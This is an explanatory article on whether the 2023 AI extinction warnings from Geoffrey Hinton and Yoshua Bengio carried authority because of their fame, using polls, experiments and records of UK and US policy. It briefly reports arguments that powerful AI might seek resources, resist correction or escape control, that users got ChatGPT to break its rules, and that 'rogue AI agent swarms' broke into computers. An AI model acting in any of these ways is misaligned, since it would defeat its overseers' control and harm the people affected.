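# Endorsements by prominent machine learning scientists and the authority of AI risk claims

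## The scientists, the warnings of 2023 and the question they raise

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped make neural networks work, and these networks underlie almost all of today's artificial intelligence (AI). In the spring of 2023 both began to warn publicly that AI could be catastrophic for humanity, and on 30 May they signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction. Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's highest prize with them, rejected the warning. So did Andrew Ng, whose courses had introduced much of the profession to machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

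Other people had argued for more than two decades that advanced AI might be catastrophically dangerous. The pioneers' support mainly changed who was making the argument. Whether that should have persuaded anyone is a question about authority, and depends on what, if anything, we can infer about a technology's dangers from some of its builders' fear of it.

### The four scientists

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units with weighted connections between them. It learns when an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. The idea was in disrepute when Hinton took it up as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972. People thought he was "completely crazy", he recalled in *Neural Net Worth*, a 2019 profile in Communications of the ACM. In 1986 he and two co-authors showed that a network can form its own internal representations of data through backpropagation,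 a method that traces an error at the output back through the network and corrects the connections behind it. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a deep neural network in ImageNet, a competition in recognising objects in photographs, and nearly halved the error rate. The field adopted neural networks soon after. Google bought the company the three had started, and Hinton worked at Google for a decade.

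Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton. The prize came after the warnings and was for much older work. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he used tools from statistical physics between 1983 and 1985 to create the Boltzmann machine, a network that can learn to recognise characteristic elements in a set of data. He is now an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto.

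Bengio, of the University of Montreal, combined neural networks with probabilistic models of sequences in the 1990s, and a system for reading handwritten cheques used those ideas. In a 2000 paper, he represented the meanings of words as points in a space with many dimensions. His group later introduced a form of attention, a mechanism that today's language models depend on. He founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and more recently LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI meant to be safe by design (LawZero, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). Canada and Germany will give LawZero up to $300 million, according to Fortin's *ALL IN 2026* (2026).

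LeCun developed convolutional networks, which look for the same feature everywhere in an image, and in the late 1980s he was the first to train one on handwritten digits. He had been a postdoc under Hinton, and he worked with Bengio at Bell Labs. He was chief AI scientist at Facebook, later Meta, for roughly twelve years until he left in late 2025 (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). His own company, AMI Labs, builds what he calls world models. He considers large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

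In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave these three the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks a critical component of computing (ACM, 2019). The citation does not mention what might go wrong with these networks.

Ng is known as much for building institutions as for his research, and he has not won a Turing Award. He co-founded the deep learning team Google Brain in 2011 and the online teaching platform Coursera in 2012, and was later chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He now heads DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI online, and AI Fund, which starts AI companies.

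They are still divided. In September 2026 Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). A fortnight later, Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) reported the opposite view from LeCun, Bengio's fellow laureate.

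### The case before 2023

Most of the people who first argued that AI could destroy humanity were outside the field that was building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded an institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, and it turned to the dangers only after he became concerned about them. Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014, was a philosopher at Oxford. Max Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0*, is a physicist, and Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on AI systems that seek power, is a philosopher. They argue, in outline, that a system much more capable than people, with goals that do not match theirs, would have reason to gather resources and resist correction, because both help with almost any goal. Stuart Russell was the main exception among them. He co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and made his own version of the case in *Human Compatible*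 (2019), though he had not made his name in neural networks.

Most leading machine learning researchers did not join in, and this understandably counted against the argument. The argument concerns what future machines will be able to do and whether their makers will be able to control them. People who do capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, seem well placed to notice if such machines are on the way. If they were unworried, an outsider could reasonably suppose they had seen a flaw the philosophers had missed.

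It is less clear that they had. In the 2019 profile in Communications of the ACM, Bengio said "It might take a very long time before we reach human-level AI," and LeCun rated the common sense of the best systems below a house cat's. Hinton recalled in May 2023 that only "a few people" had believed machines could get smarter than humans. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as saying he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more. These remarks are about how far off such machines were, and a person can agree with any of them and still accept every step of the case for danger.

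Some researchers also supported the warnings but had not said so publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers" among them, when many voiced concern in private. Hendrycks was campaigning on the issue and had a motive to say this, but the signatures he went on to collect at least partly support his claim.

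### March to May 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in mid-March 2023. The first large-scale public response was an open letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The letter came with a reading list of twelve works on the risks, including some by Bostrom, Russell, Tegmark and Carlsmith, and eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. Bengio signed on 29 March, the date given in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Hinton did not sign because he was still at Google and did not want to criticise it or other companies publicly until he had quit.

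News of his departure came on 1 May. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He warned of fake images and text that nobody could tell from the truth, lost jobs, "bad actors", and machines that humans could no longer control. He and Bengio had both changed their minds largely because the new language models were much more capable than they had expected.

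Two days later Hinton told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he was not sure there was a solution. Bengio said in an interview for *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, though he was more optimistic. The same article includes one of the earliest objections from another AI builder, Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. Gomez thought the fears were "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. Within a week of Hinton's announcement, people with famous results had spoken on both sides.

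On 22 May, Bengio (2023) published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which set out an argument in numbered steps, as the interviews had not. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. His first hypothesis is that human-level intelligence is possible in principle for computers, because brains are biological machines. His second is that a computer that learned as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read faster than any person can.

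Bengio argues that if both hypotheses hold, people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles of superintelligence. They could build a superintelligent system that sets and pursues its own goals, and it would be potentially rogue unless those goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.

Bengio grants that people may never build the dangerous AI they could build, but he describes ways it might happen anyway. Someone who wants mass death might build it on purpose once the method is public. Competing companies or armies might give their systems more and more autonomy because autonomous systems perform better. He says plainly that no AI system of 2023 was dangerous in this way, and he begins by admitting "profound disagreements among AI scientists" about loss of control.

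Bengio argues that alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals match what humans intend, is difficult. He points first to more than two decades of work in AI safety, then adds considerations of his own, such as how quickly users got ChatGPT to break its rules. On perhaps the most contested point in the argument, he therefore relies partly on less famous researchers who worked on the problem before him.

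### The extinction statement

The statement of 30 May is 22 words long. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. This commits them to the view that the risk is real enough to be worth reducing and that the effort belongs in the same class as work against those other dangers.

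They commit themselves to very little else. The sentence gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in two can sign it, and so can someone who puts it at one in a thousand and finds even that intolerable. It gives no date and doesn't specify whether the harm would come from misuse, accident or a system that escapes control. It also proposes no remedy, which is the sharpest difference from the March letter. A signatory might want a pause, a licensing system or only more research. Hendrycks told Roose that the brevity was deliberate, because the organisers wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and the right steps, and a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message".

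The statement was meant to make concern about extinction from AI respectable. According to its short preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduces, people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement is meant to overcome that obstacle. The organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the online forum LessWrong, that they hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without being dismissed. The statement gives no reasons for the concern, and the signatories' names matter more for this purpose.

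The names were impressive. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the first day, and the organisers checked each signature by email or personal contact. According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included:

- the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei);
- three Turing Award winners, the third being the cryptographer Martin Hellman;
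- authors of the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning;
- scientists behind AlphaGo and the GPT models, Hinton's former student Sutskever among them;
- professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

The release describes Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists in the world. It also notes that leaders from Meta had not signed, and neither had LeCun. Some people suspected that the warning was marketing, since several signatories sold the product they were warning about. The Los Angeles Times article *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) addressed that suspicion the same day.

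The press release made a stronger claim than the sentence it announced. Its headline put the *risk* of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had compared priorities, and one can give two dangers similar priority without thinking them equally likely or equally bad. The Center for AI Safety also described the coalition as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can show that many notable people believe this, but they can establish that it is true only if those people's belief is good evidence for it, which can't be determined from citation counts alone.

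### Did authority transfer, and should it have?

*Prestige* is the standing a scientist has from prizes, citations and famous results. *Epistemic authority* is standing that gives other people reason to believe what someone says on a subject. Nobody disputes Hinton's prestige, or his epistemic authority on how to train a neural network, but people do dispute whether he has epistemic authority on AI catastrophe. A *transfer of authority* takes place when people use prestige earned on one question as a reason to believe claims about another. *Deference* is adopting someone's view, or moving towards it, because that person holds it. A reader who becomes worried after learning from a headline that Bengio is worried has deferred to him, while a reader who works through his three claims and finds them convincing has not.

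This raises two separate questions. The first is whether authority did transfer in 2023, meaning that voters became more concerned or ministers acted differently because of who was speaking. That is a matter of psychology and politics, and surveys, experiments and government records can help to answer it. The second is whether authority should have transferred. Surveys can't settle this, because the public might follow a laureate who has no special knowledge of the matter or ignore one who is right.

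The philosopher Richard Foley calls authority derivative when the hearer has reasons to think that the speaker's information, abilities or circumstances put that speaker in an especially good position to be accurate. In these terms, the second question is whether having built neural networks puts someone in such a position to judge if later AI systems will kill people, and either answer needs an argument.

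### How a layperson can choose between experts

Most people cannot judge the technical dispute between Hinton and LeCun. They face the *novice/expert problem* of how someone without expertise can tell which of several disagreeing experts to believe. The standard treatment, Goldman's *Experts* (2001), starts by comparing the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman asks whether laypeople can run similar checks on scientists.

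An expert in his sense has a large store of true beliefs in some domain and the skill to apply them to new questions in it. A *reputational* expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between two rivals:

- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's;
- agreement from further experts with one side or the other;
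- appraisals of the two by third parties, including formal credentials;
- interests and biases that might distort an expert's judgement;
- track record, meaning how often an expert's past answers on similar questions proved true.

Prestige belongs almost entirely under the third heading, and it does little to settle this dispute, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a prize for the same achievement and still disagree. Goldman warns against simple counting, which is what a layperson would be doing under the second heading by setting two laureates against one. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert was more likely to agree when the first was right than when the first was wrong, and people who work in one field often influence one another.

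Goldman thinks that track records may be the layperson's best evidence, because questions that only experts can answer today often become questions that anyone can answer later. In 2000, for example, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A prediction of extinction is hard to check this way. If it comes true, nobody is left to update their opinion of the forecaster, and if it hasn't come true yet, a believer can say it is too early to judge. The layperson has to look instead at what the same scientists predicted about nearer things, such as how fast AI would improve.

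Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts all five tests as sensible but argues that novices cannot apply them to a hard dispute without the expertise they lack. A well-prepared debater will beat a true expert who debates badly. Agreement counts only if the experts are suitably independent, but good scientists depend on one another all the time, and it takes an insider to know how much dependence is too much. Levy argues that judging such things from outside resembles *epistemic trespassing*, in which an expert in one field passes judgement in another where they have no expertise. He thinks people actually use the tests to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. Somebody who trusts academic computer science will extend that trust to Hinton and LeCun with equal ease.

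Levy means this to cover all five kinds of evidence, but it seems strongest against the first two. Anyone can find out who was paying LeCun in 2023, or what Hinton predicted in a given year, without knowing how backpropagation works. It is harder to say how much either fact should count, and laypeople may well need help with that from the people they are assessing.

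## What the endorsements did to public opinion

If the pioneers' authority carried over to their warnings in 2023, the public should have become more inclined to believe that AI is dangerous. Most Americans agreed with the extinction statement when pollsters showed it to them that June, but their everyday worry about AI hardly changed. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that would isolate the effect of Hinton's or Bengio's name.

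### Polls before and after the warnings

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled American adults online twice in 2023. The first poll, in April, came after the pause letter but before Hinton announced that he had left Google, and received usable answers from 2,444 people. The second, on 2 and 3 June, came just after the extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and had 2,407 respondents. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the results. Both samples came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so Rethink Priorities used a statistical model to correct for differences between the respondents and the adult population, such as age, education and party.

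Many people were already concerned about AI in April. In a YouGov poll, 18% of respondents were very concerned that AI might end the human race and another 28% were somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities, which partly replicated that poll shortly afterward, estimated that 70% of adults wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. But AI ranked low among possible causes of human extinction, with only 4% picking it as the most likely and 42% picking nuclear war.

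In June, 59% agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed. Elsey and Moss also repeated an April question about how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. The share who worried at most a little fell from 71% to 68% (the April report gives 72%). This change is small. Elsey and Moss estimate that a random American in June would be more worried than a random American in April 52% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. The estimate is uncertain enough that worry may have fallen very slightly.

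This is weak evidence that the warnings failed, because daily worry is a fairly insensitive measure of belief. Someone can take Hinton's word that AI is dangerous and still rarely think about it, as most people do with nuclear war. The June poll also came within days of the statement, too early to detect any slow effect.

The probability people give to extinction would be a better measure, since it is closer to what the scientists were warning about. In June the median answer for extinction by 2100 was 15% and the mean was 26%, although the most common answer was around 1% and 13% of people said there was no chance. These answers can't be compared with those from the April poll, which asked about periods of 10 and 50 years and offered verbal options such as "moderately likely".

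### Why agreement does not show influence

The 59% figure has no baseline, so it cannot be used to measure the signatories' effect on public opinion. Nobody could have polled people on the sentence before the Center for AI Safety published it on 30 May. Many of those who agreed in June might also have agreed in April, when almost half of YouGov's respondents were already at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race.

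Elsey and Moss showed respondents the statement and do not report telling them who had signed it. Some will have known from the news. Others may have agreed without ever having heard of Bengio, because they had tried ChatGPT, had seen *The Terminator*, or thought preventing human extinction was a good idea. The statement is also easy to accept because it proposes no remedy. Elsey and Moss warn that people who agree with it may not support specific policies to act on it.

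Agreement also varies greatly with who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey at Harvard that used the same sentence, and includes some earlier results for comparison. The table compares these results with the June 2023 poll.

| Date | Respondents | Number | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | US adults (Elsey and Moss) | 2,407 | 59% |
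| July 2023 | US voters, polled by YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | 1,001 | 70% |
| 2024 | Harvard undergraduates | 273 | about 40% |
| March 2026 | Audience at a Harvard talk on AI risk, before the talk (Kestin and Soares) | 89 | 93% |

The 11-point difference between June and July 2023 could reflect a change of opinion, but it could as easily come from the switch from adults to voters or from one pollster to another. Harvard undergraduates agreed least, although they are probably more likely than most Americans to know what a Turing Award is. If the signatories' prestige had produced most of the agreement, one might have expected the students to agree most. This evidence is only suggestive, since young people were also the most sceptical group in the June 2023 poll.

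Polls about the pause letter come a little closer to testing a *source cue*, which is information about who holds a view, given to an audience along with the view or instead of the arguments for it. YouGov asked about a pause on some AI development in three wordings, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and found support between 58% and 61%. Rethink Priorities deliberately weakened the cue by telling people only that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and found 51% support.

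The lower figure would be expected if people were following the signatories. But one of YouGov's wordings also included a short statement of opposition and still got 60% support. The two organisations also used different samples, so the gap can't be attributed to the cue alone.

### Attention and the appeal of extinction

The statement drew public attention, at least for a while. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracked worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the statement was released. The peak was small, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Google Trends measures relative search volume, so "close to zero" here means very few searches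 compared with those for "AI suicide". The timing suggests that the statement caused the May 2023 peak, but a warning from less famous people might have had the same effect if newspapers had covered it as widely. Newspapers might not have done so, in which case the signatories' fame mattered because it impressed editors.

Trippenbach and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that want more public pressure on AI policy, also tested which warnings might get people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States, using 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A message scored high if people often picked it as most compelling and rarely as least compelling.

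Jobs was the most effective theme, and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Messages on jobs and children worked best when they described a risk, and less well when they appealed to consensus or to what other people thought. This last result is the test's closest evidence on authority, and it gives little reason to expect that listing eminent signatories will mobilise people.

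However, the method can only rank messages against one another, so existential risk would have come last even if its messages had moved people a good deal, as long as the others moved them more. The question was also about taking action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and a person may well believe a warning about extinction but find a warning about jobs a better reason to write to Congress. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could make a large difference, as happened with mental health, where a single line about an AI therapist lowered the average.

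Trippenbach and colleagues think the risk of extinction gets a weak public response because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond less to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. But their June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries fit the general picture, with AI ranked below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems. When pollsters raised the subject of losing control of AI, around 60% of people were concerned, a share that had held steady across various polls. It seems that by 2025 a majority had some concern about loss of control, the pioneers' main subject, but considered other problems more pressing.

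### The argument from expert opinion

One survey tested an appeal to experts directly. In 2024, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published a list of ten arguments that AI threatens humanity. The tenth was that experts think it does. Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who compiled the list, then tested the arguments on the American public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the poll, which Grace calls "small and scrappy".

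About 500 people took part in the main round. Each first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and gave a second estimate. There were ten real arguments and a control, which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

On average, the real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points. About 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The argument from expert opinion did worst, below even the argument about music. This surprised Grace, because people who are worried about extinction often appeal to experts in public.

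The wording of the argument probably explains this. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* counts AI researchers and forecasting experts among the people best placed to judge, and reports that the median members of such groups often put "substantial credence (e.g. 0.4% to 5%)" on extinction or something similar. But the respondents had started with a median estimate of 11% and a mean of 24%. One reader commented on the results that someone who has just answered 20% and then learns that experts say 5% will tend to lower their estimate. The reader also suspected that people state higher numbers than they believe, since the world would look quite different if the typical person truly expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

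If that is right, people who lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure were deferring to the experts, and the argument failed to raise estimates because the experts cited in it were less worried than the respondents.

Even so, this result is weak evidence. If the arguments were spread evenly, only about 45 people saw each one. Those people were split among three answer formats (a text box, a slider and buttons), and the format itself changed the estimates people gave. Many respondents' answers also made little sense. One person rated an argument four out of five for compellingness and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. The argument at issue cites the typical member of several groups and names nobody, so the result can't show how people would react to a Nobel laureate who is much more worried than the typical researcher.

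An earlier and much smaller round may be more relevant to the dispute between the pioneers, because in the spring of 2023 the public heard the warnings together with objections from LeCun and others. In that round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When they removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates went up overall. With only 40 people this is not a firm result, but it suggests that a few lines of disagreement can cancel or reverse the effect of a warning.

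### Trust in AI scientists

Scientists can influence the public as individuals only if the public knows who they are. Americans tend to know little about individual scientists, and *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (2018) cites earlier research on the public's inability to name a living scientist. Few voters are likely to have had an opinion of Hinton before May 2023. Most who came across him then probably saw him called the "godfather of AI" in a headline, and any authority he had with them came from that label and from their view of AI scientists in general.

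The public's general view of AI scientists is not very favourable. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a panel run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. National samples of US adults rated scientists on 13 items from 1 to 5, with higher scores being more favourable. The panel rated AI scientists in February 2024 (1,555 people) and February 2025 (1,716 people).

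In 2025, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, close to the 3.91 for scientists in general. They scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, against 3.56, and 2.67 for sharing the respondent's values, against 3.19. In both years they scored lowest on unintended consequences, which respondents thought AI science was creating. So the public regards AI scientists as competent but doesn't particularly trust them, and trust did not improve between the two years. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in June 2025 surveys, 42% of people believed AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% believed they did.

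It's hard to say how this affected the public's response to the warnings. Low trust in AI scientists could have made people discount what Hinton and Bengio said. But people who distrust those building AI might listen more closely to a builder who has just resigned and says the technology is dangerous, and the panel had no separate questions about such scientists. The warnings may also have contributed to the low scores, since Hinton and Bengio were warning largely about unintended consequences. Ratings from before May 2023 would help to settle this, but the Annenberg panel's questions about AI scientists began nine months after Hinton left Google.

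Liberals and conservatives differed less in their ratings of AI scientists than in their ratings of other scientists. Liberals rated scientists in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, and climate scientists 1.32 points higher in 2023. For AI scientists, the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Liberals and conservatives therefore probably gave fairly equal weight to an endorsement from a famous AI scientist, which they might not have done for a famous climate scientist.

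### Two live audiences

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. The audience voted before and after the debate.

In Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand, and 92% said they might change their minds. The official result was a swing of three percentage points against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners. An early count had suggested a swing twice as large. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reasonably wondered whether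 such a small change was within the margin of error, given that some people may never have sent in a second vote.

Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the result does not show this. The swing would have been the same if 10% had moved towards LeCun's side and 7% towards Bengio's. The vote shows that the audience as a whole ended up roughly where it had started, with a clear majority on Bengio's side. Each team had a Turing laureate, so the audience could not use prestige to choose between them, and most people seem to have kept the view they came with.

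Nate Soares, who spoke at the Harvard event in March 2026, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was not famous for machine learning. He and Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then discussed the case for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, followed by 13 minutes of audience questions.

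About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%; 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. The share who agreed with the extinction statement rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

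How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they already knew about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The groups had started out with similar estimates, so the event seems to have had the most effect on people who were new to the arguments.

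This audience was very unusual. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even when they answer anonymously. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote the paper about the event with Kestin, which the paper discloses.

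Still, newcomers moved towards the view of a speaker who had no Turing Award and no famous result in machine learning. This is evidence against the idea that only the pioneers could have made the public take the argument seriously. But prestige may have influenced the newcomers in another way, since Harvard's science division co-hosted the talk and a Harvard physicist shared the stage.

### What a famous name does in experiments

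A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would give the same warning to three randomly chosen groups, attributing it to Hinton for one, to an unknown professor for another and to nobody for the third, and compare how much each group's opinions changed. They could do the same with a reassurance from LeCun. No published experiment appears to have randomised Hinton's, Bengio's or LeCun's name in this way, so the size of the effect is unknown. Two experiments on other subjects give some idea of what to expect.

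Jürgen Huber and colleagues, in *Nobel and Novice* (2022), invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper for a journal. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written the paper with Sabiou Inoua, who was early in his career. Reviewers saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or no name. The share who recommended rejection was 23% with Smith's name, 48% with no name, and 65% with Inoua's.

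The paper was the same each time, so the differences presumably came from the names. The reviewers were researchers who could read and check the whole argument. The extinction statement gives newspaper readers no argument to check, so they might well rely more on the names. But Huber and colleagues used only one paper, and its subject was close to economics, where Smith had his reputation. Their experiment shows that prestige can sway judgement within roughly the same field, but it does not show that this effect carries over to a different question.

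In *Trusting the Experts* (2021), Charlotte Brand, Alex Mesoudi and Thomas Morgan studied whether prestige transfers between topics. They had 397 people take an online quiz on several topics and let them copy one another's answers. Participants gained prestige when others copied them often. The researchers then varied what people could see about the players they might copy.

When participants could choose between players with prestige on the topic in question and players with prestige across the whole quiz, they overwhelmingly chose those with prestige on the topic, even though that prestige was based on fewer questions. But when the only alternative was a set of meaningless player IDs, they preferred to copy players who had earned their prestige on a different topic. People can tell relevant prestige from irrelevant prestige and use the relevant kind when they have it, but they will use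 the irrelevant kind if it is all they have.

How this applies to AI depends on whether people see building AI and judging its dangers as the same subject. A reader who sees that the "godfather of AI" is afraid of AI will most likely assume Hinton is speaking about his own subject, and so would treat his prestige as relevant without asking whether it is.

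## What the endorsements did in government

Ministers and legislators hold hearings, write to colleagues and explain their vetoes, which leaves a record of the reasons they gave, though these may not be their real reasons. These records show that Hinton and Bengio had the attention of governments within months of their first warnings and have kept it since, but there is much less evidence that the two scientists changed the law.

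Hinton and Bengio's scientific standing has given them several ways to influence policy. Between them, they have testified at a legislature's request, briefed legislators at a private meeting arranged by a member, led an official assessment for a government, received government funding for their own research, and publicly supported a bill whose sponsor sought their support and then advertised it.

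Each of them gives a scientist access, which means only that officials listen. Access sometimes leads to agenda-setting, where officials take up a problem they would otherwise have left alone. Neither obliges a company to do anything, and a bill can fail even with a Nobel laureate's support. Governments also faced other pressures throughout. ChatGPT had made AI a subject voters talked about, companies were lobbying, and by 2026 AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

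### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

On 29 March 2023 the British government published a plan for regulating AI. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles, proposed no new law for the time being, and mentioned existential risk only in passing. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the extinction statement in a speech and attributed it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts. He added that some experts thought this would never happen, and that people did not need to lose sleep over it.

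The statement clearly played some part in this change, and a prime minister could now cite its signatories when talking about extinction. When it appeared on 30 May, Sunak responded that the government was "looking very carefully" at the matter, and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

But the government had begun to act earlier. It announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models on 24 April, a week before the news that Hinton had left Google. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of the leading AI companies, and his office listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. All three signed the extinction statement, which came out six days later, so we can't separate its effect on Sunak from that of the meeting. He also wanted Britain to be a centre of the AI industry, and a summit served that aim whatever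 he believed about extinction. The statement most likely sped up a policy already taking shape and made it easier to defend.

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". People had been warning of catastrophe for two decades, and governments were now far more willing to discuss it. Britain turned its taskforce, whose advisory board included Bengio, into the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests new models. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, but all their commitments were voluntary.

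### Bengio before the Senate

Bengio testified alongside Russell and Amodei to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Bengio told the senators that he and Hinton had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even a century, but now thought it might take only a few years or decades.

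He named four things that governments could influence to make a catastrophe less likely: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems' goals match human intentions, how capable the systems are, and how much they can do in the world. He asked for regulation through national laws and treaties, and for much more safety research, including work on defences against rogue systems that others had built.

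In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license the companies building the most capable models. This was broadly what Bengio wanted. But their subcommittee had already heard Altman, whose company had made ChatGPT, propose licensing in May, so it's hard to credit Bengio in particular. Congress did not enact the framework.

Three years later the two senators were still asking for a vote, now on a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes their letter to congressional leaders, in which they wrote that recent break-ins by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the havoc such agents could cause. (An AI agent is a program that can take actions on its own.) The senators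 could now cite actual incidents, whereas in 2023 they had to rely largely on witnesses' predictions. They do not appeal to any scientist in the passages that Solender quotes.

### The International AI Safety Report

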